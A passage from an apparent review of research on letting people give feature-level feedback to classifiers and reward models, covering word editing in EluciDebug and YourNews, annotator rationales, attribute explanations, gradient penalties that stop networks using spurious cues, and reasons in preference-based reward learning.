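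The experiment had 77 participants, none of whom had taken more than an introductory programming course. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version in which they could only label messages. Both groups started with ten labeled messages and 1,185 unlabeled ones and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

People with the full program added 34.5 words on average, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. Nearly all the removed words were among the ten the program started with. The other group labeled almost four times as many messages, about one every ten seconds.

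| | Could edit words | Could only label messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 of the classifier that participants used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 of a classifier trained on the same labels with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Editing did better in the second row, but the two groups' classifiers differed in size. The program limited the label-only group to the ten words with the highest information gain, while the other group had about 36 after editing. Kulesza and colleagues had already found that automatically choosing up to 50 words was no better than choosing ten. But when they later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labeled messages, the label-only group did better.

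That second analysis ignored the word edits, so the editing group's 47 labels alone were enough for an F1 of 0.87, slightly more than the 0.85 the group had achieved with its edits. Since both groups worked for half an hour, the best use of the time in this experiment was to label messages and train on the full vocabulary.

Editing had an advantage early on. Each action by the editing group raised F1 by 0.34 percentage points on average, compared with 0.16 for the label-only group. For the same number of actions, the label-only group never did better than the editing group, even with the full vocabulary. Editing would therefore be more useful to someone who has few messages to label or who will stop if the first few corrections have no visible effect.

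### Editing a news profile

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) reported a study in which letting readers edit their profiles made a news recommender worse. The recommender, YourNews, builds a profile for each topic from the articles a reader has opened. The profile contains the 100 highest-weighted words, and the program ranks new articles by their similarity to it. One version showed readers the profile, let them delete or add words, and reordered the articles immediately after they did. A second version hid the profile.

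Ten graduate students in information science collected articles for reports on school shootings and on food contamination. Each used the editable profile for one topic and the hidden profile for the other, in two sessions per topic. In the second session, more than 90% of the top-ranked articles were relevant with the hidden profile, significantly more than with the editable one. Of the items the students collected themselves, 75% were relevant with the editable profile, compared with 87% with the hidden one. The items collected with the editable profile also covered fewer of the main events on both topics.

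On the topic of school shootings, one student removed 15 words and added one, and only 30% of this student's top 20 recommendations were relevant. For two students who changed nothing, the figures were 94% and 100%. These results alone do not prove that editing made the recommendations worse, because poor recommendations also give people a reason to edit. The comparison with the hidden profile is better evidence, since the researchers assigned the versions at random. They also estimate that removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one, but they chose that figure because it best fitted the data from the same ten people.

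Some of the edits may have had a purpose that was not measured. In the second session, the students wanted new information, but the program kept recommending stories they had already read. Ahn and colleagues suspect that some students deleted words to push those stories down the list. Doing so would lower the measured relevance of the recommendations even if it gave the students what they wanted. This explanation does not account for why the students' reports were also worse.

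Ahn and colleagues had expected immediate updates to prevent such problems. In an earlier experiment by Waern, readers had to wait to see the effect of their edits, which improved poor profiles but usually harmed good ones. But immediate updates made no obvious difference, perhaps because readers could not tell whether the new list was better. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky's *NewsMe*, another study of an editable news profile, likewise concluded that people should use profile editing with caution.

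Control over words can also improve retrieval. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which people performed 15% better when they could see and change the words that a search engine proposed to add to their query. Editing a short list of words for one immediate purpose may be easier than revising a 100-word profile built from past reading.

### Understanding, satisfaction and trust

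People liked being able to edit features, whether or not it improved the results. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, participants rated the full version of EluciDebug 4.8 out of 6 for helpfulness and the label-only version 4.3, and they did not report a heavier workload with the full version. Several people in the label-only group complained that they had no idea what the predictions were based on, and one asked for a way to highlight key words.

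The editing group also understood the classifier better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a written test, compared with 10.4 for the other group. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to a topic. However, the scores probably exaggerate the difference in what people had learned, because only the editing group had a chart of the important words during the test. Across both groups, the correlation between understanding and the quality of a person's classifier was only 0.28.

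The editing tools may have discouraged people from labeling. Three people in the editing group labeled no messages. In the other group, everyone labeled at least 56, more than the editing group's average.

The editing group could both see explanations and correct them, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Kulesza and colleagues expect that people would be frustrated if they could see what was wrong and could not change it, but their experiment did not include a group in that position.

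The evidence about trust is weaker. The YourNews abstract says that users trusted the system more with the editable profile. In the questionnaires, though, average confidence that the system would find useful information was 3.75 out of 5 for both versions. Overall satisfaction was 3.9 with the editable profile and 3.4 with the hidden one, but the difference was not significant. (The paper describes 5 as "not at all" but treats higher scores as more favorable.) The students' rating of how useful it was to add words fell from 4.1 in the first session to 2.9 in the second, and many said they had expected their changes to have a greater effect.

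These ratings are a poor guide to whether an edit worked. The editable version of YourNews gave worse recommendations than the hidden one, but the students rated it at least as highly. A company that judged the feature by customer satisfaction could easily have kept it.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, and each offers a possible explanation for the conflicting results.

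| Study | What the system had learned from | Did people see the effect of their changes? | How the changes entered the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumpf and colleagues | 50 emails, plus those the student checked | no | deleted words and constrained weights | lower accuracy on average |
| Stumpf and colleagues | the same emails | no | ten extra training emails | higher accuracy on average |
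| Das and colleagues | 24 posts | no | larger counts or greater similarity | higher F1; mixed with unlabeled posts |
| Kulesza and colleagues | 10 messages | yes | added or deleted words, imagined occurrences | higher F1, but not than labels with all words |
| Ahn and colleagues | the articles each reader had opened | yes | added or deleted words | less relevant recommendations |

The source of the words does not explain the difference, because people could supply their own in all the studies. No study compared those words with words that only the program had proposed.

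Showing people the effect of a change is not enough to make editing safe. EluciDebug and YourNews both updated immediately, but with opposite results. EluciDebug gave more detail, including which predictions had changed. Its task was also easier to check, since anyone can open a message about hockey or baseball and see whether it is in the right folder, while judging whether a list of news articles is the best available is harder. No one tested the same editing tool with and without the extra detail, so its contribution is unknown.

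The experiment by Stumpf and colleagues comes closest to testing whether suggestions work better as hints than as rules, because it used the same suggestions both ways. But user co-training also learned from unlabeled emails, so the two methods differed in more than strictness. Ordinary co-training on the same emails, without the students' words, gave no improvement, which suggests that the words helped. Loosening the constraints hardly changed the results, so strictness was probably not the only problem. Strict edits are not always harmful, because people using EluciDebug deleted most of its original words and still improved the classifier.

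Differences in how much each system had already learned fit the results best. EluciDebug had chosen its first ten words from only ten messages, so many of the words were presumably poor and people lost little by deleting them. With the hidden profile, YourNews was already more than 90% accurate at the top of its list, so edits could improve it only slightly but could make it much worse. Waern's finding that edits helped poor profiles and harmed good ones also fits this explanation. But the tasks, programs and participants also differed between studies, and none of the experiments with untrained users assigned people to edit the same classifier at different stages of its training.

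## Rationales, visual attributes and neural networks

End users can add, delete or reweight the words in a text classifier because each feature is a word with a count. The raw features of a photograph, however, are pixels, and nobody can say whether the brightness of a single pixel indicates a forest. Neural networks cause the same problem for text because they build internal features that have no names. Researchers have therefore tried letting people highlight passages, name visual properties or mark the parts of an input that a model should ignore.

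### Highlighting the reasons for a label

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the passages in a film review that justified calling it positive or negative. They called these passages rationales. In one example, a reviewer complains that a film makes watching Eddie Murphy tedious. The annotator highlights the whole phrase and doesn't have to decide which of its words a classifier should use.

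The program makes a copy of the review without the highlighted passage, and a support vector machine then has to classify the original more confidently than the copy. If x lists the word values of a positive review and v those of the copy, the condition is

w · x − w · v ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

Here w · x is the weighted sum of the word values, μ is the required difference, and ξ is the shortfall from μ that training allows but penalizes. For a negative review, the left side changes sign.

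The difference between x and v contains only the words that disappear when the passage is removed, so the condition sets a minimum for their combined weight. If the passage is "a tedious experience", those words together have to count against the film. If "experience" is as common in praise as in criticism, training can put all the weight on "tedious". For a one-word passage, the condition is almost the same as the one Raghavan and Allan obtained from an artificial one-word document. Their documents added almost nothing in an experiment with 12 labeled articles. Zaidan and colleagues had far more data, because one of them highlighted an average of 8.55 passages in each of 1,800 reviews.

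With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 other reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. With highlights in only half of the training reviews, accuracy was 91.7%. However, a classifier trained on the highlighted passages alone did worse than one trained on the reviews with those passages removed.

Four annotators also labeled some reviews with highlighting and others without. Highlighting multiplied the time they needed for the same amount of text by 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take as long as 1,600 plain ones. Accuracy was 89.3% with the highlighted reviews and 88.5% with the plain ones. Highlighting only 400 of the 800 gave 89.2% and would take as long as labeling 1,200 plain reviews. Highlighting therefore seems to have been a slightly better use of time for most annotators. For the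 annotator whose time rose 4.5-fold, however, 800 reviews with 400 highlighted would take as long as 2,200 plain ones, more than the whole collection. The comparison is also approximate because the accuracies depend on highlights by a researcher who already knew the correct labels and was not timed on these reviews.

The annotators mostly agreed on what to highlight. Between 75% and 91% of each person's passages overlapped with someone else's. But in four cases, one annotator highlighted as praise a passage that another had partly highlighted as criticism. One of these passages was a remark that a film comes together despite its numerous flaws.

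Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treated the highlights as evidence about the weights by modeling how an annotator who knew the right weights would choose passages. The 2007 paper had already sketched this approach, partly because it doesn't require a copy of the example with the highlighted part removed, which is hard to make for images. An annotator might highlight the point where the lines cross in a handwritten 8, which distinguishes it from a 0, but turning those pixels white or black would only create a new shape.

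### "Too open to be a forest"

In *Attributes for Classifier Feedback*, Parkash and Parikh (2012) let a teacher explain a program's mistakes using attributes, which are visual properties that a person can name and a program can estimate. The program shows a picture with its guess, such as "forest". If the guess is wrong, the teacher rejects it and adds an explanation, such as "too open to be a forest". The program has already learned to score openness from pairs of pictures in which people judged one to be more open than the other. It then finds every unlabeled picture that is at least as open as the rejected one and uses these as further examples of pictures that aren't forests.

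One explanation can therefore correct the classifier with inferred labels for dozens of pictures that the teacher never sees. Some of these labels will be wrong, because a clearing may be very open and still belong to a forest. The theory of discriminative features avoids such errors by requiring the named property to separate whole groups. If the teacher later labels the clearing directly, that label replaces the inferred one.

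Parkash and Parikh tested the method on photographs of eight kinds of scene and eight celebrities. They collected explanations from workers on Mechanical Turk and replayed them in simulations with pools of 50 unlabeled pictures. For each scene and each wrong category, five workers chose the truest of 12 statements. In 18% of cases, all five chose different statements, so the simulation used no explanation.

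The explanations helped little when the teacher could also name the right category. The label "coast" gives the program a positive example of a coast and a negative example for each of the other seven categories, whereas an explanation adds negative examples for only one category. The explanations clearly helped when a picture could have several tags, such as "street" and "inside city", because a yes or no about one tag gives no information about the others.

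Parkash and Parikh write that the explanations often gave the same accuracy for a fifth of the user's time, but they counted rounds of questions rather than minutes, and choosing an explanation takes longer than rejecting a guess. Where the explanations did cut the number of rounds to a fifth, they would still save time as long as each round took less than five times as long, so some saving seems likely. An oracle that picked the most useful explanation did better than the workers, which Parkash and Parikh attribute mainly to the workers' lack of motivation.

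A picture that is barely more open than the rejected one is weaker evidence than a picture of a desert. Biswas and Parikh (2013), in *Simultaneous Active Learning of Classifiers & Attributes via Relative Feedback*, therefore weighted each picture's inferred label by the number of pictures between it and the rejected one when all are ranked by openness. If the rejected picture ranks 60th out of 100, the 62nd gets a weight of 1 and the 95th a weight of 34, before the program rescales the weights to between 0 and 1. Weights from several explanations add up, so a picture that is both too open and not natural enough counts more.

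They also removed the need to train the attribute scores in advance. "Too open to be a forest" implies that every picture already labeled as a forest is less open than this one, and these comparisons can train the openness score. A teacher can therefore introduce a new attribute at any time. Scores learned this way ranked pictures less accurately than pretrained ones but produced better classifiers, because they wrongly ruled out fewer pictures. With 60 celebrities, they ruled out about 15% of the pictures that did show the person, against about 80% for the pretrained scores. Each celebrity had only about ten training pictures, so a few wrong labels could affect most of them.

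To measure the teacher's effort, Biswas and Parikh counted how many possible labels the answers eliminated. Naming the person in one picture eliminates 59 of 60 labels. By the end of the experiments, the teacher had eliminated 13% of the labels on average, and the classifiers had reached 58% to 65% of the accuracy possible with full labeling. That is good for the effort involved, but the classifiers were still poor. Accuracy was roughly 53% for eight celebrities, compared with 84% with full labeling, 28% compared with 48% for 60 celebrities, and 44% compared with 68% for ten types of shoe. The teacher could reject a wrong guess but not give the right answer, and explanations help most in that situation.

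### Telling a neural network what to ignore

A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of calculation, so no single weight determines how much an input matters. What a program can compute is the input gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one input changed slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark inputs as irrelevant and penalized the network for having large gradients there. Training minimizes

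−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ ln ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability that it does. The last term is the usual penalty for large weights θ. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 if the person has marked input d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked inputs add nothing. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on relevant inputs, because even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the network's prediction is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

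They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits, with a small gray patch added in one corner of each. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training images right and 55% of the test images. With the patches marked as irrelevant, it matched the 96% that the same network achieved on ordinary digits. The marks came from the researchers, who knew where they had added the patches, and not from annotators.

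Two rules could classify a set of small artificial images equally well, and without marks the network always learned the same one. Marking 50 images, about 0.2% of the total, consistently made it learn the other, provided that every training step included marked images. The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is harder to set than most such values, because researchers usually choose the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, and here the held-out data would contain the same misleading patches. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size.

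Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used a similar penalty to correct an error that no one had introduced on purpose. They trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. One network, which used hyperspectral images that record many wavelengths, including invisible ones, was 99% accurate. A map of the areas that influenced its predictions showed that it identified infected samples mainly from the agar, the nutrient jelly under the leaf, which reflected light differently in those samples. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the team penalized the network for relying on anything outside the leaf.

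The table gives accuracy in percent. The first row is a version of the decoy test with pictures of clothing.

| Test | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing with decoy patches | 48 | 85 |
| Leaves, hyperspectral | 99 | 95 |
| Same leaves, agar replaced by the average background | 81 | 87 |
| Same leaves, agar replaced by the average of the whole image | 50 | 82 |
| Leaves, ordinary color | 89 | 87 |

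The 99% accuracy depended on the agar, so the fall to 95% is not a real loss. When the researchers replaced the agar with a uniform value, the corrected network was more accurate both times, and in one case the original did no better than guessing. The correction only partly worked for ordinary color images. That network continued to use the background with every setting the team tried, probably because the visible colors alone contain too little information about the disease.

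For models without gradients, Schramowski and colleagues used counterexamples. They copied a training image, kept its label and gave the irrelevant pixels random values. On the clothing images, one copy per image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as the penalty gave. Zaidan and colleagues had done the reverse, removing the relevant part of a review and expecting the prediction to weaken.

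### Why a gradient is a weaker handle than a weight

Lowering the weight of "Tuesday" in a linear classifier reduces the word's influence in every document. A gradient describes one input in one example, and it depends on the prediction as well as the input. For logistic regression with two classes, the gradient that Ross and colleagues penalize is (1 − 2p)w, where w is the word's weight and p is the predicted probability of hockey. A word with a weight of 2 has a gradient of −1.6 in a post where p is 0.9, but a gradient of 0 where p is 0.5, so the penalty disappears in the posts where the word could change the classification.

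This does little harm in a linear model, because the other posts still push down the same weight. But in a neural network, the effect of an input can differ from one example to the next. Suppose one part of a network adds max(0, brightness − 0.5) to the score, where brightness is the shade of a corner patch. In a training image with a brightness of 0.3, changing the brightness slightly does not change the score, so the gradient and the penalty are zero. In a new image with a brightness of 0.9, the same part adds 0.4 to the score. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are only a first approximation of what the model does.

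A mark on an image also identifies a place, not a property. The biologist could rule out the agar because it always lay outside the leaf. If the misleading sign had been a color cast over the leaf, no mask could have separated it from the disease spots. Even the boundary between leaf and agar is imprecise in the network, because Schramowski and colleagues applied their penalty to a late layer. Each point in that layer summarizes a whole region of the image, so a point near the edge of the leaf can still contain information about the agar.

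Language models have attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's representation of another word. After the first few layers, the representation of one word already contains information about its neighbors, so the weights are not simply a list of important words, though they look like one. For example, reducing the attention to "Tuesday" doesn't remove the information about it that is already in the representations of other words.

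### Small gains for pretrained text models

Several groups have tried to train such models on human rationales. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) report in *What to Learn, and How* that earlier methods that constrained gradients or attention had generally failed to raise accuracy significantly. They tested other methods with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. The three tasks were judging answers to questions about a passage (MultiRC), checking claims against a Wikipedia excerpt (FEVER), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI). The table gives accuracy in percent.

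| Training | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Labels and rationales, plain method | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Labels and rationales, best method | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

In the plain method, one model learns to pick out the words that people highlighted, and a second model sees only those words. This lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. Carton and colleagues tried dozens of versions, and the best gained 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4 points, though the last gain was not statistically significant. In these versions, the second model could see the whole text, with the predicted rationale marked.

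Giving BERT only the highlighted parts of the MultiRC passages raised its accuracy from 68% to 74%. But nobody highlights new texts, so a model has to find the relevant parts itself, and the benefit disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted words were missing. Including irrelevant words did much less harm.

Some rationales were also misleading. For a claim that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., the highlighted text omitted the statement that the company belongs to the Wanda Group. On MultiRC, 26% of the rationales led BERT to the wrong answer, although it answered 27% of those questions correctly when given the full text. Leaving such rationales out of training either left accuracy unchanged or reduced it, possibly because less training data remained.

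People can also explain a label in their own words. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) built a system that finds explanations people wrote for earlier examples and gives them to a language model along with the new example. On three existing data sets, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.35 points to a gain of 0.63, and none of the differences was significant. On one of these data sets, simply increasing the number of labeled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 added 1.28 points.

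The same system worked very well on an artificial task. Each example was a list of integers, and the label depended on which of two particular integers occurred more often. A hidden rule, different for each of 500 groups of examples, determined which integers to count. With 5,000 examples, accuracy was below 65% from labels alone and above 98% with explanations that stated the rule. With 50,000 examples and no explanations, it was still only 87%. Hase and Bansal concluded that an explanation can help only if the model can use it to infer something that it can't easily infer from the input. One of their five further conditions is that the model must be able to interpret the explanation. When the explanations named only the two integers that mattered, accuracy stayed at about 75%. Ross and colleagues avoid this problem because their training objective defines what a mark means.

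The most direct comparison between rationales and ordinary labels is in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from cancer registries. The task was to identify where in the body a cancer began, with 69 possible sites. The researchers started with 87,252 labeled pathology reports and added either 96,679 rationales, each as a separate short training text, or the same number of additional labeled reports. The table gives accuracy in percent for two versions of a language model pretrained on medical text.

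| Model | Original reports | With rationales | With more reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| With attention to phrases | 90.0 | 90.4 | 90.8 |

The additional reports helped more in both versions, and the researchers recommend labeling new reports if accuracy is the goal. However, they compared equal numbers of rationales and reports, not equal amounts of annotation time. A rationale contained about 14 words on average and a report almost 600. A specialist who has just read a report to check its label may need only a few seconds to highlight the reason, while labeling a new report means reading it first. Rationales could be worth collecting if highlighting were quick enough, but gains of only 0.3 and 0.4 points make this less likely. Adding only 100 to 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancer sites generally lowered overall accuracy.

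These gains are much smaller than the 3.7 points in the 2007 film review study. One likely reason is that pretraining had already supplied much of what the older classifier had to learn from labels. The methods and the amounts of training data also differed, so it is unclear from these studies how much of the gap is due to pretraining.

### What people can still add

In 2021, Hase and Bansal pointed out that for some tasks, human explanations may contain nothing that a language model hasn't already learned or can't infer. They expected models to need explanations less as a source of knowledge, but to get better at following good task descriptions. Both trends weaken the original case for labeling words. A user can now ask a language model in one sentence to sort posts into baseball and hockey, without labeling words or training a classifier.

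Where a trained classifier is still useful, programs can supply the labeled words and highlights instead of people. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that program-generated rationales were just as helpful as human ones. A language model could supply a list of hockey words for DUALIST or a GE model. The finding that people judge a word about five times as fast as a document would then matter much less, because people would do little of the judging.

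There are still reasons to train a smaller classifier. Metzner and colleagues chose one over a large language model because it is cheaper to retrain and easier to modify, and they cite evidence that simpler models can perform about as well when they have many labeled examples. A registry with millions of reports may care about such costs. But such a registry already has many labeled reports, and their experiment suggests that its specialists should spend their time labeling more.

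The sugar beet experiment supports a different reason for asking people about features. More labeled leaves from the same laboratory would have shown the same difference in the agar, so they would not have corrected the network, however many were added. The biologist's single decision corrected one of the two networks. A language model might also have flagged the agar as irrelevant, since it is common knowledge that a nutrient jelly is not a symptom.

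Other cases depend on facts that are not common knowledge. Ross and colleagues recount how a model for pneumonia patients learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of returning to the hospital. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma had received better care. Asthma is a valid sign for predicting who will return under the hospital's current practice, but a dangerous one for deciding who needs less care. Deciding whether the model should use it requires knowing how the hospital treated these patients and what the prediction is for. A user can express that decision more easily in an instruction to a language model than in a mask, but still has to check that the model follows it.

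People don't always have to mark anything. Ross and colleagues also trained a series of networks, penalizing each one for relying on the inputs that the earlier ones had used most, so that an expert could compare the results and choose. On the digits with gray patches, the second network ignored the patches and matched the accuracy on ordinary digits. The expert must be able to recognize a good reason for a prediction, which is not always possible. For example, about half of the infected sugar beet samples had no visible symptoms, and even a specialist could not say which parts of those leaves the network should use.

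## What the results imply for learning reward functions

Labels alone could not settle whether the sugar beet network should rely on the leaf or the agar. The same problem arises when a program infers people's preferences from their choices. The option a person prefers usually differs from the alternative in several ways, and the choice does not show which difference mattered.

A reward function gives each behavior a score. In reinforcement learning, a robot or language model learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. Few people can write a good reward function, so programs often learn one from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two robot paths or two written answers.

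### One choice with two explanations

The simplest learned reward, R, has the same form as a linear classifier's score, with weights w and features x. The features are now reward features, such as a path's speed or its distance from obstacles. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers option A to option B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

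This is logistic regression applied to the differences between the two options' features.

Suppose a robot is carrying soup across a kitchen, and a person chooses a slow path that spills nothing (A) over a fast path that spills some (B). If "spill-free" and "slow" are each 1 for A and 0 for B, the choice depends only on the sum of their weights. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on both, training gives each a weight of 0.34. The robot will then prefer slow paths even when it is carrying nothing.

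Now the person adds that speed is irrelevant, and the program divides the prior variance of speed's weight by 100. At the best fit, each weight equals its prior variance times 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of choosing A. Since p is the same for both features, the ratio of the weights is 100 to 1 (0.40 and 0.004). Raghavan and colleagues' method of multiplying a relevant word's counts by 10 produced the same ratio.

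A mistaken statement would be hard to correct. Suppose the person actually likes slow paths and picks the slower one in ten more comparisons between spill-free paths that differ only in speed. The weight of slowness would rise to about 1.7 with equal priors, but only to 0.05 with the reduced variance.

A GE criterion could instead use the person's estimate of how often paths with a given feature should win. For example, take a pool of path pairs that nobody has compared, where only one path in each pair is spill-free. The person expects the spill-free path to win 90% of the time, and training penalizes the model when the average win rate it predicts for those paths differs from 90%. This alone would not separate spilling from slowness. If the spill-free path is usually the slower one, slowness gains weight too, just as "goal" gained weight from "puck". The person would need to add that when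 two paths spill equally, the slower one should win only half the time. The right percentage also depends on the pool, since a spill-free path would win less often if many of the pairs involved a collision.

### Asking people which feature mattered

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) adapted the feature questions of Raghavan and colleagues to learn how people want an autonomous car to drive. Participants watched two simulated drives, chose one, and named the feature most responsible for their preference. The seven features included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

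The program treats the answer as uncertain evidence. It assumes that a person names feature f with a probability proportional to

e^(β |w_f (x_f(A) − x_f(B))|)

where β measures how reliable the answers are. At β = 0 they are random, and with a very large β the person always names the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. (One formula in the paper takes the absolute value of only the difference in features, but a later one uses the whole product.)

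For the soup, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all predict the choice of path A equally well, because each pair adds up to 1. If β is 2.5, a value the researchers used, the probability that the person names the spill is 0.92 under the first pair, 0.08 under the second and 0.5 under the third. If the person names the spill, that one answer multiplies the odds of the first pair against the second by about 12.

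In simulations with 20 different true rewards, the program learned faster with feature questions, even when the answers were noisy. Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new traffic situations, they preferred the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time. However, both methods used the same number of questions, and Basu and colleagues do not report how long the questions took to answer.

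People also seemed to compare drives more reliably when they had to give a reason. Estimates from a pilot study imply that, for two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, people would pick the better one 94% of the time with feature questions and 69% without. This may be because, when the program was going to ask about features, it chose pairs that differed in only a few of them, which would make the comparison easier.

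*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what people leave out of their explanations. If a person explains a choice between two paths by mentioning only the spill, the method treats speed as irrelevant to that pair. It swaps the two speeds to make a new training pair, in which a fast, spill-free path is preferred to a slow path that spills. Fitting both pairs together gives speed a weight of exactly zero. If two options differ in six features and the person mentions two, swapping the other four in every combination produces 15 extra pairs.

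Their main task was choosing mushrooms by six features, such as color and smell. In simulations, the method needed fewer comparisons than the alternatives, especially when only one of the six features affected the reward. One would expect this from the bandit bounds of Oswal and colleagues, which depend on the number of relevant features. The method also did better than comparisons alone when GPT-4 inferred the relevant features from people's written descriptions of flight preferences.

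A test with 36 people recruited online had similar results. But the researchers gave these participants reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the participants were not expressing their own tastes. The test therefore shows that people can report a rule they have been given, which may be easier than knowing why they prefer something.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked people about their own preferences. A language model first proposed ten named features for each subject, such as "humor intensity" for films and "privacy" for moral dilemmas. Participants made 20 choices. After each one, some of them saw three statements about what the choice implied, which they could either keep or remove, or adjust on a five-level scale. Training minimizes

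−Σ ln P(choice) + (λ/2) Σₖ wₖ² + (μ/2) Σₖ (wₖ − aₖ)²

The first sum runs over the person's choices, aₖ is a value for feature k calculated from the person's answers, and λ and μ are settings. The answers move the center of the prior but do not change its width for individual features. In the soup example, saying that speed is irrelevant would set aₖ for speed to zero. If aₖ for spills is also zero, the two weights stay equal, so the person must also say they like spill-free paths.

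The table gives gains in accuracy, in percentage points, at predicting choices left out of training. The first gain is relative to ten random features, and the other two are relative to the ten named features without people's answers.

| Choices | People | Named features | Keep or remove statements | Adjust statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 450 | +8.1 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Films | 449 | +6.8 | −0.7 | +2.6 |

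Random features are a weak baseline. For films, ten features chosen automatically to capture the most variation were about as good at predicting choices as the named features. The advantage of named features is that people can answer questions about them, and those answers improved accuracy in three of the four tests.

### Marks and reasons for neural networks

When a program sees only pixels, a person can mark the objects that matter. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) had trainers judge a game-playing program's actions as good or bad and mark the relevant objects on the screen. The program blurs everything else and learns to give each action the same value with or without the blurring.

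With simulated trainers, the marks clearly helped in four of five games. In two of them, the program needed 35% less experience to play nearly perfectly. Blurring whole images without using the marks did not help. The program failed to learn any of the five games when the network's attention was forced to match the marks.

Human trainers tested the method on a driving game, with three runs per method and at most 30 minutes of training per run. They gave an average of 2,405 judgments without marks and 2,026 with them, and the program learned considerably better with marks. Marking was quick because software had already outlined the cars and lanes, so trainers only had to deselect the irrelevant ones. The comparison is fair on time, but it covers only one game. The program also received the game's own score, and it learned which actions to take rather than learning a reward function from the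 trainers.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons for 350 comparisons of robot paths, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Their neural network learned to predict both the preferred path and the reasons. They also tested a simple penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards, which needs no extra answers from people. The robot then trained on a task reward plus the learned reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal without a collision and the percentage of blind comparisons in which three judges preferred the robot's path.

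| Result | Weight of learned reward | Comparisons only | With reasons | With penalty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.1 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| Success | 0.2 | 65.0 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| Preferred by judges | 0.1 | 33.1 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| Preferred by judges | 0.2 | 23.1 | 66.6 | 81.8 | 80.0 |

Reasons helped in every row without the penalty. But the penalty alone always did better than reasons alone, and adding reasons to the penalty improved only one of the four results, possibly because nothing in the training forces the reward to depend on the reasons. The network predicts the reasons separately from the reward, so it could correctly predict "safe clearance" and still give clearance little weight in the reward.

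### Reasons for preferring one written answer

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to choose between two answers, mark the passages they liked or disliked, and give reasons, such as wordiness. Marking passages and giving reasons raised the time per pair from 419 to 455 seconds, or 9%. Highlighting had slowed Zaidan and colleagues' annotators far more. The increase may have been smaller here because annotators already had to read two long answers carefully to choose between them.

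A language model rewrote the passages marked as disliked one at a time, and further training taught it to prefer each new version to the previous one. The marks therefore did not train a reward model directly. Human judges compared the results, and CH-Wang and colleagues converted the judgments into Elo ratings. The new model scored 1,634, against 1,465 for one trained on ordinary choices. The 169-point gap means that people would prefer the new model's answers about 73% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test whether the language model could have improved its answers as much without human marks.

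Annotators' written comments can serve the same purpose. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to convert comments into yes-or-no judgments, such as whether code is readable. It kept only judgments where every annotator had raised a similar point, about 100,000 of 1.2 million. The resulting reward model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, two tests of picking the better answer. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers scored 78.5% and 68.9%.

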